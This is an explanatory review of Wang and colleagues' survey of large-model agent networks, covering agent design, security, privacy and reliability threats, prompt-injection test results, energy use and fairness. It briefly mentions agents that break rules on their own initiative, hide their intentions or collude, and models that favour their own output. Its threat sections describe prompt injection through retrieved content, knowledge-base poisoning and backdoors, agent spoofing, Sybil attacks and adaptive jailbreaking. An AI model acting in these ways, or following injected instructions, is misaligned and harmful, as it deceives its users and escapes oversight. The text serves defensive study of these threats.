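# Wang et al.'s survey of large model agents: its threats, defences and open research directions

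## What is the survey, and what does it mean by a network of agents?

An AI agent is a program, or a robot under a program's control, that receives a goal from a person and works towards it in steps the person did not spell out. Since about 2023, developers have built most new agents around large models, the general-purpose AI models of text, images or both that also power chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Large Model Based Agents* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) surveys research on such agents, especially on what happens when many of them work together without a person in between. In the survey, "LM" means large model, and an "LM agent" is a program or robot that uses one to plan, remember, act and communicate. An LM agent network is a set of LM agents that exchange data, computation and knowledge to do tasks together. The survey describes how agents work and connect, classifies the threats to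 their security, privacy and reliability along with the defences, and ends with four directions for research.

Yuntao Wang of Xi'an Jiaotong University and six co-authors posted the first version of this survey on 22 September 2024 under the title "Large Model Agents". A revision of 8 January 2025 changed the title to "Large Model Based Agents" and added two authors, Jiawen Kang and Dusit Niyato, who had already written together about running large models over mobile networks. IEEE Communications Surveys and Tutorials, a journal of review articles for communications engineers, accepted the paper in May 2025. The journal printed it as Wang, Pan and colleagues' *Large Model-Based Agents* in volume 28 (2026), pages 1906 to 1949. The survey is a little older than its print date suggests, since the authors posted their last revision on 2 June 2025 and most of the research they cover dates from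 2024 or before.

The survey appeared in a journal for communications engineers, which explains much of its approach. These readers want to know where a model runs, what has to be sent over the link to it, and how long that takes, and those questions shape the survey's whole picture of an agent.

### One agent in five modules

Wang and colleagues divide an LM agent into five modules: planning, memory, action, interaction and security. One of their examples is a household cleaning robot. Suppose its owner asks it to get the living room ready for guests.

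The planning module turns that request into steps: clear the toys, vacuum, mop. It can plan all of them before the robot moves. In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes out a sequence of steps, each building on the one before. In tree-of-thought reasoning, it tries several branches and backs out of the bad ones. A plan made in advance can't adjust if the vacuum jams on a sock, so other methods use the result of each action to update the plan. ReAct, a widely used method, has the model write out its reasoning as it acts and adjust the plan as results come in. Reflexion adds a written critique of a failed attempt, which the model reads before it tries again.

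The memory module holds what the planner needs. Short-term memory is the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can process at one time. For the robot, it covers the current job. Long-term memory is a store outside the model that the agent searches. The robot's store might contain the floor plan and a note that the fringe of the rug clogs the brush. An agent can also search manuals, databases or the web and add the passages it finds to the request before the model answers, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation.

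Turning language into action is hard because a sentence such as "put the toys away" does not correspond to any motor command. One method in the survey matches each step of the model's plan to an action that the machine can perform. In VirtualHome, a simulated household, this raised the share of executable plans from 18% to 79%, though an executable plan can still be wrong. SayCan, a robot system from Google, scores each possible action on how useful the language model rates it and how likely the robot is to succeed at it from where it stands. Its developers tried it on 101 tasks in a real kitchen. The action module also covers software tools, such as search engines and file browsers, which are the only way an agent without a body can act.

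Interaction means exchanges with people, other agents and the surroundings. For example, the robot asks a person whether a cardboard box is rubbish, or agrees with a second robot on which of them will cover the hallway.

The security module is supposed to oversee the rest of the agent, block harmful actions, protect private data and adapt as new threats appear. It is the least concrete of the five modules. Wang and colleagues describe working methods for planning and memory, but for security they mostly list what the module ought to do. The one defensive tool they name there, PentestGPT, searches networks for weaknesses and does not protect an agent from within.

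### Brain, body and the three places a model can run

Wang and colleagues call the large model and its modules the agent's "brain", and the machine with its wheels, brush and sensors the "body". They call traffic between a brain and its own body intra-agent communication, and traffic between agents inter-agent communication. The robot may carry a small model on board, or send its camera images to a server and wait for instructions. The brain often works with a digital twin of the body, a virtual copy that sensor data keep up to date. An agent that runs a machine can use the twin to predict wear and schedule a repair before anything breaks.

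So even a single agent can depend on a network link and be exposed to its problems. A delay between brain and body is a nuisance in a vacuum cleaner but dangerous in a car.

The places where a model can run form three layers, which engineers call cloud, edge and end. The survey gives each a typical model size, counted in parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets:

| Layer | Where the model runs | Typical size |
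|---|---|---|
| Cloud | Large data centres | Over 100 billion parameters |
| Edge | Servers near the user | 10 to 50 billion |
| End | The phone, car or robot itself | Up to 10 billion |

The bands are rough and leave a gap between 50 and 100 billion parameters. Memory accounts for much of the difference. In a common format that uses two bytes per parameter, a model with 10 billion parameters needs 20 gigabytes just to store them, and one with 100 billion needs 200.

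Some agents cannot run entirely in the cloud, even though the best models are there. Wang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which may have to react within 10 milliseconds and may produce up to 4 terabytes of sensor data a day. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip to a data centre 1,000 kilometres away takes the full 10 milliseconds and leaves no time for the model to compute. Four terabytes a day, spread evenly over 24 hours, is about 370 megabits per second from one car. Fast decisions therefore have to be made in the car or close to it, and the car has to select which data to send on.

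The survey's study of road accidents shows how the layers can share a job. Agents on mobile devices, with models of up to 10 billion parameters, describe the scene from where they are. Agents on edge servers, with larger models and a wider view, combine the descriptions into a full report and a plan of action. Engineers can also split one large model across several machines. EdgeShard, which does this across edge devices and cloud servers, reduced delay by up to half and doubled the number of requests it could handle.

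### What agents share, and in what order they work

Agents in a network do not always have the same goals. The survey includes agents that compete and agents that cooperate on some matters but keep others private. It focuses mostly on full cooperation, which it categorizes by what the agents share.

Data cooperation means agents pool their sensor data. Cars on the same road can merge their readings, so each has data on objects that a lorry blocks from its own cameras. Agents may also combine different types of data. One system for disaster sites uses colour images and height maps together to find vehicles among the debris.

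In computation cooperation the agents divide the work itself, either among several agents on one task or across the cloud, edge and end layers.

Knowledge cooperation means sharing what agents have learned. Some of that knowledge is explicit, stored in databases or in knowledge graphs, which record facts as links between named things. Sharing it means copying and updating records. The rest is implicit in a model's parameters and much harder to share. Developers can train a small model on the answers of a large one, or merge the parameters of several models into one. They can also keep the models separate and combine their answers, but then every model has to run for every question.

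The survey also classifies collaboration on computation by the order in which agents work. In horizontal collaboration, several agents work independently at the same time, and the system merges their results. In the survey's example of deciding whether to buy a share, one agent studies the price trend, another the news and another the industry. This gives several angles on the question, but the system needs a method for settling disagreements. In vertical collaboration, the agents work in sequence, each using the result of the one before. With a medical scan, one agent extracts visual features, the next analyses them and the last produces a diagnosis. Hybrid collaboration mixes the two, and Wang and colleagues expect most practical systems to use it.

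Wang et al. warn that a vertical chain passes early mistakes along to the end. They don't put a number on the problem, but a simple example shows how errors accumulate. If a chain has ten steps, each step is right 95% of the time, errors are independent, and no later step corrects an earlier one, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95^10, or about 60%. To raise that to 90%, each step would have to be right about 99% of the time.

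Hybrid collaboration could, in theory, reduce this problem. Suppose three agents work on every step and the system accepts the answer that at least two of them give. If each is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 99.3% of the time, and all ten steps succeed about 93% of the time. This takes three times the computation. The improvement also depends heavily on the errors being independent, which is doubtful when the three agents run on the same model and read the same misleading document. They may well then agree on the same wrong answer, and the vote would add computation but little accuracy.

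### What changed between the first version and the last

The biggest change concerns hallucination, meaning output that is plausible but false, or that conflicts with the request, the context or the source. In September 2024 the authors placed it first among the security threats and called it "brand-new". In the final version they give it its own section, on reliability. The new arrangement is better because security normally implies an attacker, and a model can hallucinate without one. In the final version the authors also describe the problem as unavoidable in models that work by probability. Reliability and security still overlap here, since an attacker can provoke or spread false output on purpose.

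The first version also lists agent hijacking, in which an attacker corrupts training data so that an agent carries out extra tasks at its owner's expense. The final version adds authentication threats, which arise when an agent cannot verify who or what it is connected to. This addition makes the list fit the survey's subject better, because the problem grows with every agent and outside service that joins the network.

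The four closing directions kept their headings from the first version to the last:

- energy-efficient and green LM agents
- fair and explainable LM agents
- cyber-physical-social secure LM agent systems, where software, machines and people affect one another
- a value ecosystem of LM agents, in which agents exchange data, knowledge, resources and money by themselves

The text under the headings hardly changed either, apart from copy-edits. Shrinking a model "without significantly affecting" its accuracy became shrinking it "with minimal impact on accuracy". A "trade-off" between a model's complexity and how well people can explain its output became "balancing" the two, and work spread over "multiple devices" was now spread over "edge nodes". The research agenda that the journal printed in 2026 is therefore in substance that of September 2024. The new section on reliability did not add a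 fifth direction. It ends by calling for agents to check each other's output and credibility, but the closing list does not include this.

Wang and colleagues claim that their networking view is new. Their survey treats the location of each model, the traffic between agents and the threats to both as one subject. Earlier surveys had covered single agents, the security of language models, and the use of large models on edge servers, and Guo and colleagues had already reviewed multi-agent systems in 2024.

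Wang et al. illustrate this view with early agents such as AutoGPT, an open-source program that split a goal into sub-tasks and had GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 work through them. By late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they work both alone and in large teams.

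## Which threats and defences does it list, and how well do the defences hold?

Wang and colleagues group the threats to agent networks into security, privacy and reliability. Security threats interfere with how agents work, privacy threats expose data, models or prompts, and reliability problems lead to wrong output. The table lists the threats in the final version, the defences given for each, and the limits the authors admit.

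| Threat | How it works | Defences listed | Limits admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication (security) | An attacker poses as a user, an agent or an outside service | Extra identity checks for risky requests; approval by several agents | Certificates, encryption and multi-factor login work less well as collaboration grows complex |
| Denial of service (security) | Costly inputs or floods of requests exhaust an agent's computing power | A cap on energy per request; decoy agents that draw the attack | The cap depends on the chosen threshold and generalises poorly |
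| Adversarial inputs and prompt hacking (security) | Crafted text or images cause errors, get past safety rules or pass as instructions | Training on attack examples; filters on input and output; trial attacks before release | Filters need much computation; one hardening method lowers performance on ordinary tasks |
| Poisoning and backdoors (security) | Corrupted data or agents produce wrong results, in general or only when a trigger appears | Removal of suspect data; random noise in training; detection of triggers | Slower training, possible loss of accuracy, little testing on large models |
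| Memorised training data (privacy) | Crafted questions draw out details that the model saw in training | Removal of personal data and duplicates; random noise in training; leak tests | Duplicates are hard to match; attackers could misuse the leak tests |
| Stolen models and prompts (privacy) | An attacker copies a model's abilities, or works out a valuable prompt from its output | Watermarks; ownership records on a blockchain; small changes to output | Ownership records do not prevent theft; watermarks fail against attacks on the text's meaning |
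| Leaks from queries and between agents (privacy) | Agents retain secrets from users' questions; eavesdroppers or compromised agents read messages | No specific method | Computing on encrypted data is hard when the data are natural language |
| Hallucination (reliability) | A model produces false output, and other agents may accept it | Cleaner data; retrieval of trusted facts; detection and correction | Detection is costly and works only on whole sentences; some hallucination will remain |

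The evidence for the last column is uneven. Wang and colleagues record the limits of individual published defences in three summary tables, but those tables have no row for authentication or for leaks between agents, two of the threats that belong most clearly to networks. The privacy section closes by naming two main categories, memorised data and stolen intellectual property, neither of which covers leaks between agents.

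### Threats that depend on the network

Many threats in the table affect a single chatbot as much as a network of agents. For example, an attacker can copy a model's abilities by querying it repeatedly, whether or not it communicates with other models. Other threats require several agents, or become much worse when there are several.

In agent spoofing, an attacker takes over or impersonates an agent in a workflow. In a vertical chain, every later agent then builds on the false result. The attack does less damage in a horizontal group, where the attacker's agent is one of several contributors, unless other agents collude with it. *A Survey on the Unique Security of Autonomous and Collaborative LLM Agents* (2026) attributes the problem to how agents exchange messages, often without strong checks on who sent a message, whether it was altered in transit, or where its contents came from.

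In prompt injection through retrieved data, an attacker puts instructions in a web page or document without having to impersonate anyone, and an agent that opens it for information may follow them. Conventional software keeps commands apart from data, but a large model receives both as language and cannot reliably distinguish them. In a network, one agent may read the page and another may do the damage. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on multi-agent security, describes an attack in which outside content passes through trusted agents to one that can run code or send email. Each handover looks valid to the receiving agent, and the violation becomes clear only when someone traces the instruction back to its origin and checks who authorised it.

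Poisoned knowledge bases can do harm long after the attack. In PoisonedRAG, Zou and colleagues steered a model's answers by adding a few false texts to the knowledge base it searched. If someone plants a false note in the cleaning robot's long-term memory, the robot, or any other agent that searches the same memory, may act on it weeks later.

Chained poisoned instructions spread as agents communicate with each other. In the survey's example, a group of agents gives advice on weight loss, and one poisoned agent's misleading recommendation undermines the group's decision. AgentMonitor, a system from Chan and colleagues, predicts how well a team of agents will perform and corrects their output as they work. It cut harmful content by 6.2% and raised helpful content by 1.8%, a modest gain for a defence aimed at this problem.

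Hallucinations can also cascade along the same path without an attacker. A model sometimes makes an early mistake and keeps its later output consistent with it, and a vertical chain then passes the mistake on. Most of the survey's remedies act on one model at a time, for example by cleaning its training data or checking its answers against trusted sources. They reduce how many mistakes enter the chain but do little about those already in it.

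Encryption gives only limited protection to exchanges between agents. Wang and colleagues single out two advanced methods that work poorly for these exchanges. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting them. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs. Both work best on short, fixed calculations, such as adding up salaries. An agent that receives a message in natural language has to run a large model on it, which takes billions of arithmetic operations, and each operation takes far more computation under encryption. Ordinary encryption is fast, but it protects a message only in transit. The receiving agent has to decrypt the message to use it, so a compromised recipient can read everything.

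Text can also reveal information that the user never stated. *Security of Internet of Agents* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a later survey by three of the same researchers and a new co-author, gives the example of a user who mentions waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. An agent can infer that the user is in Melbourne, which has an unusual traffic rule of that name. A filter that removes place names would have found nothing to remove, because the user never named a city.

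### Approval by several agents

One of the survey's two proposals against false identities is cooperative authentication. When agents work together over a long period, each independently checks another agent's output or request for anything abnormal, and the output enters the shared work only if enough of them approve. These checks give little evidence of who the agent is, but they could catch an impostor whose work is visibly wrong. Wang and colleagues offer the method as an idea and report no experiment.

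Suppose at least three of five agents must approve an output, and each approves 20% of bad outputs. If their errors are independent, the chance that exactly three approve a bad output is 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8², or 5.1%. Adding the cases where four or five approve brings the total to about 5.8%, compared with 20% for a single checker. If all five agents run on one model and fail together, 20% of bad outputs still pass. Requiring all five to approve would reduce the pass rate to 0.03% if their errors are independent, but leave it at 20% if they fail together.

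Real models fall somewhere between these two cases. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often ten AI judges made mistakes on the same items. They found an average correlation of 0.21 between pairs of judges, where 0 means that two judges' errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always err together. If the five agents had the same correlation, the share of bad outputs that pass would depend on why their errors are correlated. If the agents act as one in 21% of cases and judge independently in the rest, about 9% of bad outputs would pass. If the cause is instead that some bad outputs are harder to spot than others, a standard statistical model (the beta-binomial) gives about 13%.

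Using models from different companies may help, but only to a degree. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models' errors overlap more when they share a developer or base architecture, or when both are accurate. Hossain and colleagues found stronger dependence among the most accurate judges, including judges from different providers. Choosing the most accurate models could therefore be a poor way to get independent opinions.

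*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how much shared errors can weaken a majority vote. A vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one of the 15 had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but the vote missed some of these answers because models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The questions were legal and nobody was attacking the models, so the exact figures will not carry over to agents that check each other's work. The pattern is still a problem for cooperative authentication, which cannot detect errors that its checkers share.

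Attackers can also join the vote. If an attacker controls one of the five agents and the other four still make independent errors, the share of bad outputs that pass rises from 5.8% to about 18%. With two agents it is 49%, and with three the attacker decides the result. In a Sybil attack, which *Security of Internet of Agents* covers, one attacker registers many fake agents to form a majority. So a vote on outputs works only if something else has already established who is allowed to vote.

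### How the defences have fared since

The survey's best-known figures come from an earlier generation of models. Shumailov and colleagues raised the energy use and delay of AI services up to 30-fold with inputs designed to waste computation. AutoDefense uses multiple agents to review a model's answers and replace harmful ones. On GPT-3.5, it reduced the success rate of jailbreaks (attempts to get past a model's safety rules) from 55.74% to 7.95%.

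Figures like these show how well a defence handles a given set of attacks, but a real attacker sees what fails and tries something else. Wang and colleagues describe RedAgent, a team of agents that looks for weaknesses in this way, learning from each failed attempt. It got past most of the models it tried in fewer than five queries. Its developers also found that models connected to outside data or tools were easier to attack than models on their own, which suggests that agents may also be easier to attack, since they depend on both.

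In later tests that count repeated attempts, the success rate depends heavily on how many the attacker gets. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test of that model, which Anthropic released in late 2025, by the security firm Gray Swan. A single strong prompt injection succeeded 4.7% of the time. With ten attempts the rate was 33.6%, and with 100 it was 63%. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 would succeed more than 99% of the time. The measured 63% suggests that some targets resist however often the attacker tries, while others fail after a few attempts.

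The success of an attack depends as much on the setting as on persistence. The February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, in which the developer reports its own tests of the model, breaks the results down by setting. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment failed. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% for the model alone, and additional safeguards lowered it to 57.1%.

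Results improved during 2026. Digital Applied (2026) summarises the system card for Claude Fable 5, which covers adaptive attacks on coding, meaning attacks that change in response to what the model does. With 200 attempts per scenario, their success rate was 0.41%, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. For Claude Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attack on a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. In a general Gray Swan test, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. If that test is comparable with the one from late 2025, results improved greatly in less than a year.

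Training and filters have become more effective since the survey appeared. They now nearly always hold against attacks through text in a browser or a coding tool, at least in the developer's own tests. Less controlled routes remain harder to defend. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates when an attack comes directly through the chat, and higher ones when it comes through tools and outside content. Agents in a network get most of what they read through tools and outside content.

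All of these rates are for one agent at a time, and none of the tests measures how a compromised agent affects others. If malicious text reached 1,000 agents and took over 0.41% of them, the attacker would control about four, and each could then send messages to other agents that trust it.

Wang and colleagues also expected attacks to become automated. They describe networks of hijacked devices that use large models to study a target, find its most critical agent and flood that agent with requests. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). The centre found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and judged that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. These findings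 support the survey's prediction about automation, but don't yet show its more inventive attacks.

### Errors and gaps in the taxonomy

The survey contains at least two errors that could mislead someone using it as a catalogue. *Ethicist* (2023) presents a method for extracting private training data, but Wang and colleagues write that it "resists" such extraction. The method trains an input that leads a model to reproduce memorised text, then estimates how likely each result is to be genuine. The survey does place Ethicist in its passage on attacks, so the mistake is only in the description. The survey also misdescribes prompt injection through retrieved data. The attacker inserts the crafted prompts into the data and the agent reads them, but Wang and colleagues write that agents insert them.

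The same group's *Security of Internet of Agents*, from May 2025, covers networks better in several respects. It has separate entries for Sybil attacks and for agents that gain more access than their role allows. It also covers agents that hide their intentions, collude, or take the benefits of teamwork without doing their share. The earlier survey mentions collusion and abuse of access only in passing. The newer one adds theft from the knowledge bases that agents search. In one study it cites, an automated attacker recovered more than 70% of a private knowledge base by refining its questions. It also has a separate category for attacks on machines with physical effects.

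The survey's defences are less developed than its list of threats. Its summary table lists the same defence, access control, for all five threats to identity. Access control is a reasonable defence against an agent that oversteps its role, but it does much less against one that has legitimate access and lies about why it wants it. The newer list of threats also omits model theft and treats hallucination as a problem of trust between agents.

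Both surveys pay most attention to attackers, but harm can also start with the agents themselves, as METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found in August 2026 when it investigated a large group of OpenAI agents. The older survey's reliability category could cover unintentional mistakes, but neither survey has an obvious category for an agent that breaks rules on its own initiative. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) classifies threats by whether they originate inside the agent, with an outside attacker, or in the interaction between an agent and its surroundings. The first category can include rule-breaking agents because it covers poor decisions and values that differ from what people intended.

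Yang and colleagues make a more basic change by following an attack from where it enters, through the exchanges it crosses, to the damage it does to the whole system. An attacker may control outside content, a user's account, one of the agents, or shared equipment such as the coordinator. They sort the damage into seven types. One is "loss of independence", where agents that should provide separate evidence have come to depend on each other. This failure undermines cooperative authentication, and Yang and colleagues note that a shared model can cause it without collusion.

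They also ask whether a threat needs a network, which researchers can test by removing the interaction between agents and seeing whether the harm disappears, shrinks or stays the same. By this test, much of the older survey's list describes weaknesses of single models that happen to be in a network. A network inherits the faults of its parts, so the list isn't wrong, but it gives an engineer little help in deciding whether to fix the model or the connections between agents.

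The survey also offers little on how to clean up a network after an attack succeeds. Its defences are meant to keep attacks out or catch them as they happen, so false notes may remain in shared memory, and agents may still hold permissions that a compromised agent passed on. Yang and colleagues find that researchers have studied recovery much less than the spread of attacks.

Research on networks is sparse more generally. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, sorted 116 papers by the part of the system under threat and how long the threat takes to unfold. Only 6.3% of the entries covered threats that involve several agents, their wider ecosystem or their governance and that develop over the two longest timescales, although Chu rates these threats the most severe. No benchmark in the review tests any threat on those timescales, so researchers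 cannot yet measure whether defences against slow attacks are improving.

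## Can agents be made energy-efficient, fair and explainable without losing accuracy?

In their first two research directions, Wang and colleagues warn that smaller models, which save energy, may fail at difficult tasks, and that making a model fair or explainable may reduce its accuracy. They give no measurements for either claim, and each is true of some methods but not others.

### Saving energy

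Quantization stores each of a model's parameters with fewer digits. Going from two bytes per parameter to half a byte cuts the model's storage by three quarters, so the chip has less data to move for each word the model produces. Pruning removes parameters, or whole parts of the network, that contribute little to the output. Distillation trains a small model on a large one's answers. Edge computing moves work out of data centres, and efficient hardware does more arithmetic for the same energy.

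The survey first says that compression has a minimal effect on accuracy, then warns that a compressed model may be unable to handle complex tasks. Both can be true, because small losses add up over the steps of a task, as they do along a vertical chain of agents. If compression lowers a model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 98%, its success rate on a task of 20 independent steps falls from 82% to 67%.

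A comparison of energy use therefore has to count failures. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026) describes energy per successful goal, which is the energy used by all attempts, including failed ones, divided by the number of goals achieved. In the example, compression lowers this figure only if each attempt uses less than about 82% of the energy it used before. Quantization might well save that much, but the agent would still fail a third of the time.

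Other methods save energy without changing the model. In batching, a server handles several requests together, so it reads the parameters once for all of them. When Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) increased the load on a server from 1 to 16 requests per second in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, the energy per token (a word or piece of a word) fell by a factor of 3.2. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few words and the large model checks them, which is faster than having the large model write every word.

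Edge computing can lose the benefit of batching, since a phone with one user rarely has several requests to combine. It may still use less energy than a central server if it runs a smaller model on a low-power chip. The survey notes that edge computing reduces the load on central servers, but this does not show that it lowers total energy use.

### The 175,000 Danes

The survey gives one figure for energy. It reports that ChatGPT uses about as much electricity to answer one question from each of 590 million users as 175,000 Danes use in a month. An average Dane uses about 133 kilowatt-hours a month, so each question would take roughly 40 watt-hours, enough to run a 10-watt bulb for four hours.

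That is ten times the figure assumed in the original source. Wang and colleagues cite *A Survey on ChatGPT* (2023), an earlier paper by four of the same authors and a colleague, which contains nearly the same sentence. That paper cites Ludvigsen's article *ChatGPT's electricity consumption* (2023), which starts from an estimate of 590 million visits to ChatGPT in January 2023. Ludvigsen did not know how many questions people asked per visit, so the article gives estimates for one, five and ten. For the energy per question, Ludvigsen used 50%, 75% and 100% of 3.96 Wh, the average for BLOOM, an open model about the size of GPT-3.

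The nine combinations give a range from 8,762 to 175,234 Danes. The survey uses the highest figure, which assumes ten questions per visit, or 5.9 billion questions in total. The 2023 survey reported the visits as users and gave one question instead of ten. With one question per visit and the same 3.96 Wh per question, the estimate is about 17,500 Danes.

Ludvigsen warned of great uncertainty, and expected batching to make ChatGPT more efficient than BLOOM, which had handled its requests one by one. Neither survey includes the range or the warning. *Misinformation by Omission* (2025) found similar omissions in journalism. Of the 100 news articles it examined on ChatGPT's energy use, 75% repeated estimates without mentioning their uncertainty or citing a source.

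Better figures have appeared since. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.24 Wh in May 2025, including the energy for idle machines and cooling. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* estimates 0.3 Wh for a typical question to GPT-4o, and *How Hungry is AI?* (2025) estimates 0.42 Wh for a short one. At Google's figure, answering one question from each of 590 million people would use about as much electricity as 1,060 Danes use in a month.

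Ludvigsen's figure of 3.96 Wh was plausible for its time. Google reports that the energy used by its median prompt fell 33-fold in a year, which implies about 8 Wh in May 2024. The survey's main error is in the number of questions.

### From a question to a task

Energy figures for chat questions are a poor guide to agents, because one request to an agent can trigger many model calls. In *The real energy use of agentic AI* (The Climate Brink, August 2026), climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analysed eight weeks of personal use of the coding agent Claude Code. The 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 model calls. Hausfather estimates about 150 Wh per prompt, with a range of 60 to 290 Wh.

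At each step the agent rereads everything it has read and done so far, and this rereading accounted for about 96% of the tokens. New text from the model made up 0.4%. Rereading stored text takes less energy than processing new text, but no provider publishes how much less, which is a large part of the uncertainty.

Luo and colleagues directly measured the energy used by an open model with 27 billion parameters as it worked on 50 real software problems, on a server with two graphics chips. Each task took about 830 Wh on average. The chips accounted for only 56% of the server's power, so measuring them alone would have missed almost half.

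The agent used 63 times as much energy per token of output as the same server when it was busy answering chat requests. Most of this gap seems to come from running one task at a time. When the server solved single maths problems, without tools or a growing history, it used 32 times as much per token as in busy service. The agent's extra reading and its pauses for tools roughly doubled that figure. A data centre that runs many agents together should therefore do much better than 830 Wh with a model of this size.

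| Unit of work | Energy (Wh) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One question, according to the survey | about 40 | Misreading of a 2023 estimate |
| One question, highest assumption in that estimate | 3.96 | BLOOM, without batching |
| Median Gemini text prompt, May 2025 | 0.24 | Measured in Google's data centres |
| One prompt to a coding agent, 2026 | 150 (60 to 290) | Estimated from one user's logs |
| One software problem, 2026 | 830 | Measured on one server, one task at a time |

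Adding agents usually increases energy use. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) compared prompting a model directly with using one, two and four agents on five kinds of software task, and found that energy use generally rose at each step. *When Is Smaller Greener?* reports a similar comparison of small open models, in which a single agent with tools gave the best balance of performance and cost, and a team added overhead for little gain. But an agent can use less energy than a single call to the model if a tool replaces long generated text.

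*Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) applies the same reasoning to whole organisations. An employer that multiplies the number of questions its staff ask by the energy a typical question uses will leave out the calls that agents make on their own. The evidence remains thin, and *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a review from November, describes the energy use of agents as "largely unexplored".

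### The whole life cycle and the total

Wang and colleagues list energy use over an agent's whole life cycle as an open problem, and it still is. Google's figure leaves out training, outside networks and users' devices. In *TokWatt*, Bahi (2026) collected 134 published estimates of the energy that AI systems use for each task. None of those that give a figure per task includes the manufacture of the hardware. These gaps matter especially for edge computing, because an agent that ran entirely on a phone would be counted as using no energy under Google's method.

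So far, efficiency gains have not reduced data centres' total electricity use. Nvidia's data-centre chips can do about 150 times as much arithmetic per unit of energy as in 2016, according to Hausfather. Yet Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* reports that data centres' electricity use has grown by 12% a year since 2017, to about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024. Bahi cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner of 565 terawatt-hours for 2026, up from 447 in 2025.

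Hausfather sees this as a case of the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases demand so much that total consumption rises. The figures are consistent with that, but they don't prove that efficiency caused the growth. Demand might have risen anyway, and servers built for AI account for only 31% of Gartner's total for 2026. Still, a change in what people ask for can easily outweigh a gain in efficiency. Using Hausfather's estimate for the agent, Bahi puts a coding agent's task at about 440 times the energy of a short chat answer, while Google's saving over a year was 33-fold.

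### Fairness in one model

Wang et al. name three ways to reduce bias while a model is in training. Suppose a lender has records of 100 borrowers from each of two groups, and 60 in group A repaid their loans but only 40 in group B. Reweighting changes how much each record counts, so that the groups look equally likely to repay. A repaid loan would count as 0.83 in group A and 1.25 in group B, with the weights reversed for unpaid loans. Adversarial debiasing trains a second model to predict a borrower's group from the first model's output, and penalises the first model when the prediction is right. A fairness constraint sets a limit the model must meet, such as a maximum gap between the groups' approval rates.

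The survey's sources for these methods are a poor match, because none of them covers agents that make decisions about people. For fairness constraints it cites a 2012 paper on cellular networks, where fairness means sharing transmission capacity among phones. Its source for reweighting is about detecting shadows in photographs, and its source for adversarial debiasing is about image models.

Whether fairness reduces accuracy depends on the definition of fairness. Imagine a model that predicts perfectly which of 200 loan applicants will repay. If a rule required a 50% approval rate in both groups, the model would have to reject ten good borrowers from group A and accept ten bad ones from group B, which would lower its accuracy from 100% to 90%. If the rule instead required good borrowers to have the same chance of approval in both groups, its accuracy wouldn't change, because it already approves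 all of them. Real models make mistakes, so they may lose some accuracy under either rule. Wang and colleagues recognise that ideas of fairness vary between cultures and over time, but they don't discuss how the choice of definition affects accuracy.

### Bias between agents

All three methods work on one model at a time, but a group can develop a bias that its members lack. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had language-model agents play a naming game. In each round, two agents each picked a name from a list and earned a reward if the names matched. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds. The whole population still settled on one name, and some names won much more often than others even when individual agents showed no initial preference. The bias in this game was harmless, but the result suggests that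 testing each agent separately is not enough to detect group bias.

Agents may also favour text written by AI. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI Bias*, asked models to choose between two products, academic papers or films, one described by a person and the other by a language model. The models tended to choose the item with the AI-written description, and their preference was stronger than that of human raters. If an agent that screens job applications has the same tendency, applicants who write their own letters would be at a disadvantage.

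Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) found a related problem in newer models. When tested on Epoch's own research work, the models preferred their own output to better human work. The survey's trade-off does not apply to cases like this, because the bias is also an error of judgement and correcting it should make a model both fairer and more accurate.

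### Explaining one decision

The survey names three methods for explaining a model's output. LIME makes many small changes to an input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model that holds near that one case. A counterfactual explanation gives a small change that would have led to a different result, such as "with £3,000 more income, you would have got the loan". SHAP divides the credit for an output among the inputs, using a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing the gains of cooperation:

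φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the credit for input i, n is the number of inputs, and v(S) is the model's output when it is given only the inputs in the set S. The sum runs over every set that leaves out i. This is equivalent to adding the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much the output changes when input i is added.

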